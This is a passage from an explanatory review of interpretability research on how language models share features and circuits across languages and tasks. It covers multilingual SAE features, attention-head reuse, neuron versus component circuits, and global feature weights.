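In Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model they trained on only the other four languages showed the same pattern, so sharing in the middle layers doesn't depend on English. In the 4-layer models, the score was similar in every layer. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge. That may be right, but they trained the 4-layer models on simple stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so the models differ in more than size.

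### The effect of text length

Jermyn and Gurnee revisited the results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) and report that overlap increases with the length of the text, which complicates the paragraph measurement.

Overlap between texts could rise with their length even without any shared meaning. Suppose a group of features is unrelated to topic or language, and each feature is active on a random 1 percent of tokens. A ten-token text would activate about 10 percent of the group, and two unrelated texts would have an overlap of about 0.05. At 500 tokens, each text would activate nearly all of the group, and the overlap would be about 0.99. Position features or weak, spurious activations could have a similar effect in a real model. Alternatively, the model may build up a fuller representation of the topic as it reads, and this representation may be similar across languages.

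To choose between these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. First and last sentences are about the same length on average, so if overlap came only from accumulated noise, both should show about the same amount. Last sentences usually overlapped more with their translations than first sentences did. For unrelated paragraphs, first sentences had more overlap than last sentences.

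Both results favour the idea that the model's representation gets richer, though features for the start of a document could also explain some of the overlap between unrelated first sentences. The test doesn't measure how much of the increase over whole paragraphs comes from accumulation. Anthropic also asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. A raw overlap figure means little without the length of the texts and the overlap between unrelated texts of the same length.

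### Separating meaning from script, language and wording

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, largely avoids the accumulation problem by comparing only the features active at the last token of each sentence. Averaging over the whole sentence separated translations from unrelated sentences less cleanly. He used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing the words.

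| Sentences compared | What differs | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

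The figures are averages over all 62 layers. Karne's SAEs have roughly 10 to 20 active features per token. If each sentence has 15 active features, an index of 0.39 means two sentences share about eight, whereas unrelated sentences share three or four. The overlap between the English originals and the Russian paraphrases was again highest near the middle of the model, peaking at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

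Karne then checked whether individual features are as general as they look. He took features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and whose automatically generated labels described its content. At layer 53, these features were inactive 7.3 percent of the time on an English paraphrase and 30.1 percent of the time on the Serbian version. They were inactive more often when the Serbian was written in Cyrillic (34.6 percent) than when the same words were written in Latin script (25.6 percent).

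A feature that seems language-independent in two languages may therefore be less reliable in a third. Karne suggests that the model more consistently represents forms it saw often in training, though he has no direct evidence of this. He also points out that when one feature is inactive, a more general one may be active in its place, so an inactive feature doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the content.

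### English as the default output

Features in the middle of the model that are shared across languages affect the output word more directly in some languages than in others. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on extra features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

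The features for an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on "large". They work mainly by suppressing other features that would suppress "large" in English and promote it in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output. Harrasse and colleagues see a similar pattern in their small models, where the dominant language has fewer features that are active on most of its tokens. If a model produces English by default, it needs fewer signals to select English.

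Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found evidence of an English default in open models without using a dictionary. They chose sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

When the successful run was a translation into English, copying at around layer 16 made most outputs switch to English. A stream from a run on a different sentence worked just as well, so the state copied at that depth supplied the language but not the content. One layer later, a stream from the matching sentence gave better translations than one from a different sentence. Switching to a language other than English usually required copying at layers 22 to 24 and was less successful. At best, 44 percent of outputs switched from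 Khmer to Chinese, and only 8 percent switched between Ukrainian and Russian.

Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same order, though at different depths and with a more gradual transition in Llama. All three are pretrained models that haven't been finetuned for chat, so the details may not carry over to Haiku. But the results make it less likely that the English default is a quirk of one model or its dictionary.

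### Subject–verb agreement

Grammar provides a comparison within one language. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an early study of circuits built from SAE features, examined how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject. They used four constructions:

| Construction | Prompt | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
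| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each construction, they made pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They measured the model's preference for one verb form as m, the difference between the log probabilities of the two forms. A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when its activity a takes the value it has on the other prompt:

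IE = m(prompt, with a set to its value on the other prompt) − m(prompt)

Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate them and kept the features with the largest estimated effects.

The circuit for agreement across a relative clause has features that detect the subject's number and promote the matching verb forms. Other features detect the boundary of the clause and help carry the number past it. This circuit overlaps significantly with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase, and less with the other two. This fits the grammar, since a second noun stands between the subject and its verb in "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars", while the subject comes immediately before the verb in the other two constructions. The model seems to use the same features to handle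 the intervening noun, whether it is in a relative clause or a prepositional phrase.

Marks and colleagues selected features by their estimated effect on the verb, so their result is better evidence of shared influence than a count of active features. But the model is very small, and the relative-clause circuit, which has 86 nodes, recovers only 21 percent of the model's performance above a baseline with every node set to its average activity. The rest of the computation could overlap more than the circuit does, or less.

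Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance, but fewer than 100 feature nodes to explain most of it. However, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that more recent work has found circuits of MLP activations as sparse as those built from SAE features. The advantage of features in this comparison may therefore depend on which neuron-level units a researcher chooses.

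### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether languages share features for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. They studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activity at layer 16 whether, for example, a sentence contains a plural. They then ranked SAE features by their estimated effect on the probe and compared the top 32 across languages.

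The overlap reached 50 percent for some concepts, which would mean two languages shared about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Llama and Aya had similar overlap for most concepts, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical features.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61 percent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent, so the probes rely mostly on a small number of very general features.

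A probe is separate from the model, which may not use everything the probe can read. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed one feature per concept while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other concepts. It failed in some cases, and they had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept and language. Some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the generated text.

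*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles, cites Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that circuits for subject–verb agreement are very similar across languages.

### Interpreting overlap figures

These figures have different denominators, so they don't show that the antonym circuit, with 20 of 27 features in common, is more multilingual than grammar, with at most 50 percent. The 27 are features that researchers had already grouped as multilingual, Karne's sets contain every feature active at one token, and Brinkmann and colleagues compared the 32 features that matter most to a probe. Each figure is useful mainly for comparisons within its own study, with the same dictionary and texts of similar length.

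Activation counts show that translations share many more features than unrelated texts do, and that the sharing is concentrated in the middle layers. This is hard to explain unless the model represents some meanings the same way across languages. Counts also cover far more text than anyone could study with interventions.

Activation counts can't establish that shared features do the same job. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the features for singular number and masculine gender overlap by 40.6 percent, compared with an average of 13.9 percent between different concepts. Singular and masculine are different concepts, but many languages mark both on the same word, as French does with "il". Two computations can therefore share features because they tend to occur together.

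Low overlap is equally hard to interpret, because a dictionary can miss a signal that matters. When Qian and Scherrer copied Gemma's whole residual stream from one run to another at the layer where the output switches to English, 76 to 97 percent of outputs were in English. They tried to produce the same switch with the SAE features that best distinguished the two runs, but the share of English outputs stayed between 0 and 5 percent, the same as without any intervention, even when they used up to 100 features or quadrupled the strength. The dictionary reconstructs Gemma's activity well, so poor reconstruction is an unlikely explanation.

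They found the reverse for closely related languages. Fifty features captured 91 to 95 percent of the average difference between prompts that ask for Norwegian Nynorsk and prompts that ask for Swedish, and the same was true of Ukrainian and Russian. Changing the features they had identified for these languages, or copying the whole residual stream at that position, almost never changed the output language. The model may determine the output language at other positions or across several layers at once. A count of active features would therefore show a clear difference between the two prompts at a position where changing those features has almost no effect.

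## Comparing circuits across tasks at the level of heads, neurons and features

Translations and grammatical constructions are variations on a single task. Before dictionaries of features became common, researchers studied whether a model also reuses components across different tasks, mainly by looking at attention heads. They found tasks whose circuits share most of their heads. Newer measurements with smaller units show how much the overlap depends on the unit counted.

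### Two tasks that share attention heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In indirect-object identification (IOI), the model reads text such as "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several items in the prompt and copy it, although they look different.

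To find the circuits, Merullo and colleagues used path patching, which measures how one head affects one later part of the model. It requires two prompts with different answers:

1. Run both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the second prompt again with one head's output taken from the first prompt. Hold every later head at its stored value, except the one under study.
3. Run the second prompt once more with the new value of that later head, and measure how far the model's preference shifts between the two answers.

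They started with the attention heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that influence those. They let the MLP outputs change but counted only heads as parts of the circuit.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "Tom". Mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise the score of whatever they attend to, so the model outputs "Anna". A negative mover head attends to "Tom" and lowers its score.

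For Colored Objects, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" appears in both the list and the question, and mostly the same mover heads copy the colour. The middle step differs because content-gatherer heads pick up which object the question is about and direct the mover heads to its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

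Keeping the 2 percent most important heads at each step gave circuits for IOI and Colored Objects that share 25 heads. The IOI circuit has four others (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and the Colored Objects circuit has three (all content gatherers). The overlap is 25 of the 32 heads that appear in at least one circuit, or 78 percent. Two sets of this size drawn at random from 384 heads would share about two.

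### Repairing one circuit with another

GPT-2 Medium always answers the Colored Objects question with one of the three listed colours, but it chooses the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't help the model choose. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent and the model made no new mistakes.

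The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of anything it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to help. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 percent.

The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing only these heads raised accuracy to 81.5 percent, but their direct effect on the output was too small to explain the gain. They worked mainly through the mover heads, which paid less attention to the wrong colours and as much or more to the right one, as expected from the IOI circuit. The link between inhibition and mover heads therefore has the same role in both tasks once it receives the right input, though the model doesn't use it well on Colored Objects without this change.

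It is hard to know how typical the 78 percent overlap is, because Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects for seeming to need the same strategy as IOI. They also examined two tasks that seemed to need different strategies: completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and naming a country's capital. Only 17 to 25 percent of the components in those circuits also appear in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits. These percentages are relative to the size of one circuit. Measured as intersection over union, like the 78 percent, they would be about 7 to 10 percent.

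The tasks also shared fewer heads in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of GPT-2 XL's most important IOI heads also behave as mover heads on Colored Objects. A larger model has more heads that can perform the same function, so two tasks can use the same procedure with different heads.

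### The same head with different outputs

A shared head can also do different things in different tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a clear case while comparing instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They converted each attention head's output directly into vocabulary scores and looked at the ten highest-scoring words. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, these include words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms.

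Across 17 simple tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both prompting styles. The criterion is fairly loose, since a head qualifies if at least one of its top ten words matches a prepared list on at least 10 percent of the prompts. Earlier work on function vectors, a different kind of task representation, found mostly separate heads for the two styles, so the 73 percent overlap doesn't describe everything the model does to recognise a task.

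Yang and colleagues then checked whether the outputs of these heads are interchangeable. They averaged the outputs over many prompts of one style and inserted the averages into prompts that don't specify a task, such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many of these heads.

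One head in layer 16 produces words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital, with both prompting styles, but words like "companies" when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. A researcher who knew only that the head belongs to both circuits couldn't tell that it sends a different signal in each, though its function in both could be described as indicating what kind of answer the prompt requires. The output of a CLT feature, by contrast, can change only in strength.

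In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested reuse by selecting heads on one task and ablating them on another. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using artificial prompts with different numbers of the letters B and C. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task in ordinary language that asked which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Zeroing random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. Heads chosen for one ordering of the letters sometimes had the wrong effect on another ordering, so the reuse has limits even within the artificial task.

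A comparison with random heads shows that the chosen heads are unusually important for the second task. Their importance may not come from anything the two tasks have in common, since some heads may be necessary for almost anything the model does.

### Consistency and specificity

To separate these possibilities, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard school science questions from the ARC benchmark. The study used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each model, it found one set of circuits made of components and another made of individual MLP neurons.

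They scored every unit on 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt came with a corrupted version that has a different answer, and the score estimates how much a unit's activity affects the probability of the correct answer:

score = (activity on one version − activity on the other) × gradient

They calculated the gradient in two ways. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages it over five points between the two versions. Relevance patching (RelP) calculates it once, holding some quantities fixed, such as the attention patterns.

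The circuit for a single prompt consists of the 10 percent of units with the highest scores. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. Li and Subramani use these to define two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt:

reuse = average over prompts of |task circuit ∩ prompt circuit| / |prompt circuit|

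A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other circuits does:

specificity gap for task A = (drop in accuracy on A after ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A after ablating each of the other five circuits)

If ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 30 points on average, the gap would be 50 points.

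| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse within a task | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are very consistent across the prompts of a task, but under EAP-IG, zeroing the circuit for any other task harms addition about as much as zeroing addition's own circuit. The gap is slightly larger under RelP, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it is over 13 points. It is close to zero in the other three models. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but few neurons recur across the prompts of a task. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced each unit's activity with its average instead of zero.

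A circuit can be highly consistent without performing its task. When Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training, component circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens, when the model still performed at about chance on most of the tasks.

They also split each pair of component circuits into the shared part and the parts specific to one task. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. So even at this coarse level, addition has some components of its own, but none of the other tasks clearly does.

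### How unit size affects overlap

Suppose that two circuits each contain a random tenth of a model's units. They are expected to have a hundredth of the units in common, and together they cover nineteen hundredths. For any share p:

expected Jaccard index ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

With p = 0.1 this is about 0.05, whether the model has 200 units or 200,000, so unit size makes little difference to the overlap of randomly chosen circuits. Unit size still matters because a large unit can contain many unrelated computations, and two tasks count as sharing the unit even if they use different parts of it.

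If two unrelated tasks each depend on 100 neurons scattered at random across a model with 26 MLP blocks of 10,000 neurons each, the tasks will almost certainly have no neurons in common. But the chance that a task uses no neurons in a given block is (25/26)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. Each task will therefore use nearly all of the blocks, and a researcher who compares the tasks by block will find almost complete overlap.

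Something close to this happens in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. A tenth of these 234 components is about 24. Under EAP-IG, the MLP blocks score so high that they fill nearly all the places. Two circuits made up of 24 of the 26 blocks must have at least 22 in common, giving a Jaccard index of at least 0.85 however different the tasks are. The addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and shares an average of 20 components with the other tasks' circuits. It would share about as many if the blocks in those circuits were chosen at random. Li and Subramani found identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic in one of the Gemma models.

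The specificity gap has the same problem. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. A model without them will presumably fail at almost everything, so the ablation can't show whether different tasks use different neurons inside the blocks. A fair random control is also difficult to construct. Li and Subramani draw the control from outside the circuit and aim for the same mix of heads and blocks, but Llama has no MLP blocks outside the addition circuit.

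The EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, which often means a head is contributing little. Another attends to the digits in addition problems, the truth values in Boolean expressions and the names in IOI. This head may do something useful in all three tasks, such as finding the relevant items, but Li and Subramani examined only where it attends and not what it writes. The layer-16 head that switches between "cities" and "companies" is a reason to check both where a head attends and what it writes.

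Li and Subramani conclude that earlier studies of shared components, including the comparison of IOI and Colored Objects, couldn't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This criticism is fair for the overlap figure but applies less to the study as a whole, because Merullo and colleagues excluded MLP blocks from the 78 percent overlap, found much lower overlap with two other tasks, and tested how the inhibition heads affect the mover heads. The last test supports a shared role regardless of how much the circuits overlap.

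### Disagreement between attribution methods

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different units as important. Their scores for components on the same prompt have an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same ranking. For the same task, their component circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.23 and their neuron circuits have an index of 0.16. EAP-IG's own component circuits for two different tasks overlap more, with an average index of 0.56.

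The choice of method therefore changes a component circuit more than the choice of task does, partly because EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks. The general contrast between components and neurons is more reliable than any single list of units because both methods support it. Anyone claiming that two tasks share a particular head or neuron should check whether it appears under more than one method, or intervene on it directly.

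### Neurons as the unit of comparison

Neurons avoid the problem of size, and they are parts of the model itself. Researchers had still favoured learned features in earlier studies of circuits, partly because neuron circuits seemed to need far more units. Arora and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because it treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as neurons, instead of using the hidden neurons that the MLP combines to produce that vector.

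Arora and colleagues repeated the subject–verb agreement experiments on Llama 3.1 8B using the MLP's hidden neurons. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from output coordinates. A likely explanation is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function separately to each hidden neuron but not to the output coordinates, which encourages the model to align what it represents with individual hidden neurons.

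When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, the hidden-neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made from SAE features. Using RelP instead removed the difference. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and ablating those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. Neuron circuits also have no error term, and a researcher can follow the same neurons throughout training without fitting a new dictionary.

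These results show that neurons are an adequate unit for describing a circuit compactly, but not that a neuron means the same thing in every circuit it belongs to. Because of superposition, two tasks can use the same neuron for different reasons. A shared neuron is better evidence of reuse than a shared MLP block, because one neuron can do much less than a whole block, but its role in each task still has to be tested.

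The small size of the agreement circuit also helps explain the low consistency of neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10 percent for a single prompt contains about 24,000 neurons. If a few hundred neurons can account for most of a behaviour, many of the 24,000 probably make little difference, and there is no reason to expect the same ones on every prompt. Consistency is somewhat higher with a stricter cutoff. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent, or about 2,400 neurons per prompt, the task circuit for addition had about 350 neurons, so reuse on addition can't exceed about 15 percent even at this cutoff, compared with 4 percent at the looser one. Neurons do vary a lot between prompts, but less than the 3.9 percent figure suggests.

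### Feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B

Features might combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with public SAEs of the residual stream, one per layer, each with about 16,000 features. They call the result preliminary because it covers one model and one type of dictionary.

| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
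|---|---|---|---|
| Units in total | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average size of a task circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse within a task | 91–100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Reuse on addition | over 90% | 4% | 41% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits are about as specific as neuron circuits and affect accuracy similarly, with roughly a tenth as many units. They are more consistent on average, but most of the difference comes from addition. Without addition, average reuse is about 13 percent for features and 10 percent for neurons. These percentages also have different bases, because Li and Subramani took the top 10 percent of features whose activity differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, which gives 1,000 to 3,000 features per prompt, compared with 24,000 neurons.

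Feature splitting could lower measured reuse, since a larger dictionary can divide one consistent feature into several inconsistent ones. Li and Subramani repeated part of the experiment with SAEs four times as large. Reuse was unchanged for IOI and the colour questions and fell slightly for addition. Splitting beyond the original dictionary size therefore has little effect on reuse in these tasks, though the original SAEs may already have split some features.

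The two kinds of circuit also cover different parts of the computation. Neurons belong only to MLPs, while features of the residual stream can also represent what attention heads have written there. But the SAEs miss between 6 and 53 percent of the variance in the stream, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani left this part in place when they ablated features, so any information it carried could still reach the output. Transcoder features, which imitate the MLPs, would be more comparable to neurons.

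In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a feature can recur across prompts without being important. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 features appear in at least half of the IOI prompt circuits, but the model still answers every prompt correctly without them. Ablating each prompt's own top 10 percent of features lowers the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name change with the prompt.

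Addition is different, since removing its recurring features eliminates all of the model's accuracy. But the threshold for these circuits would exclude a lookup feature like the one for 6 and 9, because only 2 percent of two-digit sums have those endings. A model that adds with many lookup features would use different ones for different sums, so it would seem inconsistent even if its method never changed. Low consistency among small units therefore isn't evidence that a model lacks a general method for a task.

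### Widely reused features and low average overlap

Neuron circuits for different tasks have a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 in any of the five models, apart from the two closely related ARC tasks. Many tasks could still share a few neurons, which an average over whole circuits detects poorly.

Take 100 imaginary tasks, each with a circuit of 226 features, the average size in Gemma-2-2B. Suppose that five features belong to every circuit and all the others belong to only one. The Jaccard index for any two tasks is then

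5 / (226 + 226 − 5) ≈ 0.011

The index treats every unit as equally important, so this overlap looks negligible even though the model uses five features in all 100 tasks. If those five carry out an important step, they may matter more than the hundreds of features specific to each task.

The neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B show a milder version of this pattern. The circuit for addition has about 850 neurons and shares an average of 25 with another task's circuit. This is nearly three times the roughly nine neurons that two random sets of the same sizes would share, even though the Jaccard index is only about 0.008.

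Ablating another task's circuit still removes 26 to 31 percent of the model's accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the ARC tasks. This could be because the shared neurons are important, or because removing about 2,000 neurons disrupts the model enough to affect any task. Ablating only the shared neurons would help decide between these explanations. Li and Subramani ran that experiment only on components, using those that appear on every prompt of both tasks. At that threshold, the neuron circuits share almost no neurons, but the looser threshold of half the prompts leaves enough shared neurons to run it on neurons too.

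The low overlap between neuron or feature circuits is therefore compatible with Haiku's 6-and-9 feature and with the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Finding units like these requires counting how many tasks each unit contributes to and measuring its effect on each task. Some researchers have begun to do this for features that recur across tasks learned from examples in the prompt.

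## Does a reused feature do the same thing each time?

A feature's output differs only in strength between prompts, but the rest of the model can use that output differently, even in simple arithmetic.

### One sum with two uses

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the start of a line of code that checks whether two values are equal. The model correctly continued with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for "4 + 5" have two competing effects. They push the model to output 9, as they would in a plain sum, and they also activate later parts of the circuit that use 9 as an intermediate step towards 27. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the second effect.

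A threshold is enough to produce this kind of switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later feature for "9 times 3" activates only when its input is above 4. The "4 + 5" features contribute 3 in both prompts, and features for the multiplication add 2 in the longer one. After "4 + 5 =" the later feature's input is 3, so it stays inactive. In the longer expression its input is 5, so it activates.

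Whether the "4 + 5" features play the same role therefore depends on how one describes that role. They supply the sum of 4 and 5 in both cases, but they supply the final answer only in the plain sum. The evidence for the longer expression is one attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call suggestive of a general strategy. One could test this by replacing the "4 + 5" features with features for "4 + 6", which should change the plain sum's answer to 10 and the longer expression's to 30.

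### Features with several facets

A feature can also contribute to an answer through only part of what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a facet. Suppose a feature in the "Texas" supernode on the Dallas prompt responds to texts about Texas law. It can help the model reach "Austin" because it indicates Texas, not because of its connection with law. In a question about which court hears an appeal, the legal facet could matter more.

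Researchers choose which aspect of features to emphasise when they group them into supernodes. In the antonym experiment, many features seemed to respond just to the word "small". Lindsey and colleagues selected those that most influenced the answer, and these seemed to represent size. A different selection might make more sense on a prompt about small print in a contract. Two graphs can therefore use the same supernode name for different features, or place the same feature in supernodes with different names, so matching names or shared features are not enough to establish that the role is the same.

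### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph shows only what a feature does on one prompt. To see what it could do on any prompt, researchers can look at global weights, which are connections between features that don't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues start with the virtual weight between a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer:

V(s→t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers before t) · (encoder vector of t)

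The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the same dot product as for a transcoder, except that s has several decoder vectors. It leaves out any effects s has on t through attention heads or other features.

A feature's virtual weights are the same on every prompt, so in this narrow sense it always does the same thing. But most of its targets are inactive on any given prompt, and many of its connections never matter. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

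Chance alone can produce a lot of interference. Suppose ten million features respond to random directions in a stream with 2,000 dimensions, and all vectors have length 1. A new feature's weights to most of them would be close to zero, but about 40 would exceed 0.1. A researcher who sorted these weights by size could find dozens of meaningless connections above a real one.

One feature in the 18-layer research model promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games.

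### Weighting by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues reduce interference by taking into account how often two features are active together. Their measure is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × average(a(s) × a(t)) / average(a(t))

Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features, and the averages are over many tokens of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation so that weak target activations, which are often polysemantic, count for less. If the two features are never active together, their TWERA is zero, however large the virtual weight.

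With this weighting, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. Its connections to another game-name feature and to an ultimate frisbee feature, which were sensible and already had large virtual weights, stayed near the top.

However, besides removing accidental connections, the correction can raise the rank of pairs with very small weights. In an invented example, one pair of features has a virtual weight of 0.5 but is rarely active together, so the fraction is 0.02 and the TWERA is 0.01. Another pair has a virtual weight of only 0.01 but is often active together, so the fraction is 4 and the TWERA is 0.04. The second pair ranks higher, though its weight is 50 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with high TWERA values, and acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on how often features occur together.

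TWERA also understates inhibition. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features that lead the model to decline a question. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are seldom active together, so TWERA can make the connection look negligible even when it is important.

TWERA's bigger limitation for questions about reuse is that it averages over contexts. If a feature has one role in most texts and another in a few, the common role dominates the average. A high value shows that a connection is typical of the feature, but not that it operates wherever the feature is active.

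The measure can still show how a general feature receives input from many specific ones. Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA to find features that feed into one for harmful requests, and many of these represented particular kinds of harm. They also traced connections forward from the harmful-request feature to features involved in refusals. As a check, they built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features had strong global connections to one another and fell into several loose groups based on their outputs, so refusal is probably not a single operation that one feature carries out.

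### Global weights for addition

Restricting the set of features is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. This cutoff keeps a lookup feature for 6 and 9, which is active on about 200 sums.

In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on these sums. With the same invented numbers as before, a feature would have only about a 1 percent chance of having any accidental weight above 0.1 among 2,931 others. Most of the connections in the restricted set make sense without weighting by co-activation, and they form a more general version of the circuit for 36+59.

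Some features also affect the output directly. The 6-and-9 feature promotes numbers ending in 5, and the rough features promote numbers in the right range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

These weights are good evidence that the lookup feature plays the same role across sums. The same connections that help turn 36+59 into 95 are available for 16+29 and 86+9. But the weights are easiest to interpret when restricted to sums, and that restriction leaves out the contexts in which the role might change. For example, a feature for journals founded around 1960, or one for a multiplication that follows a sum, may never be active on a plain two-digit sum.

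### Removing one feature in many contexts

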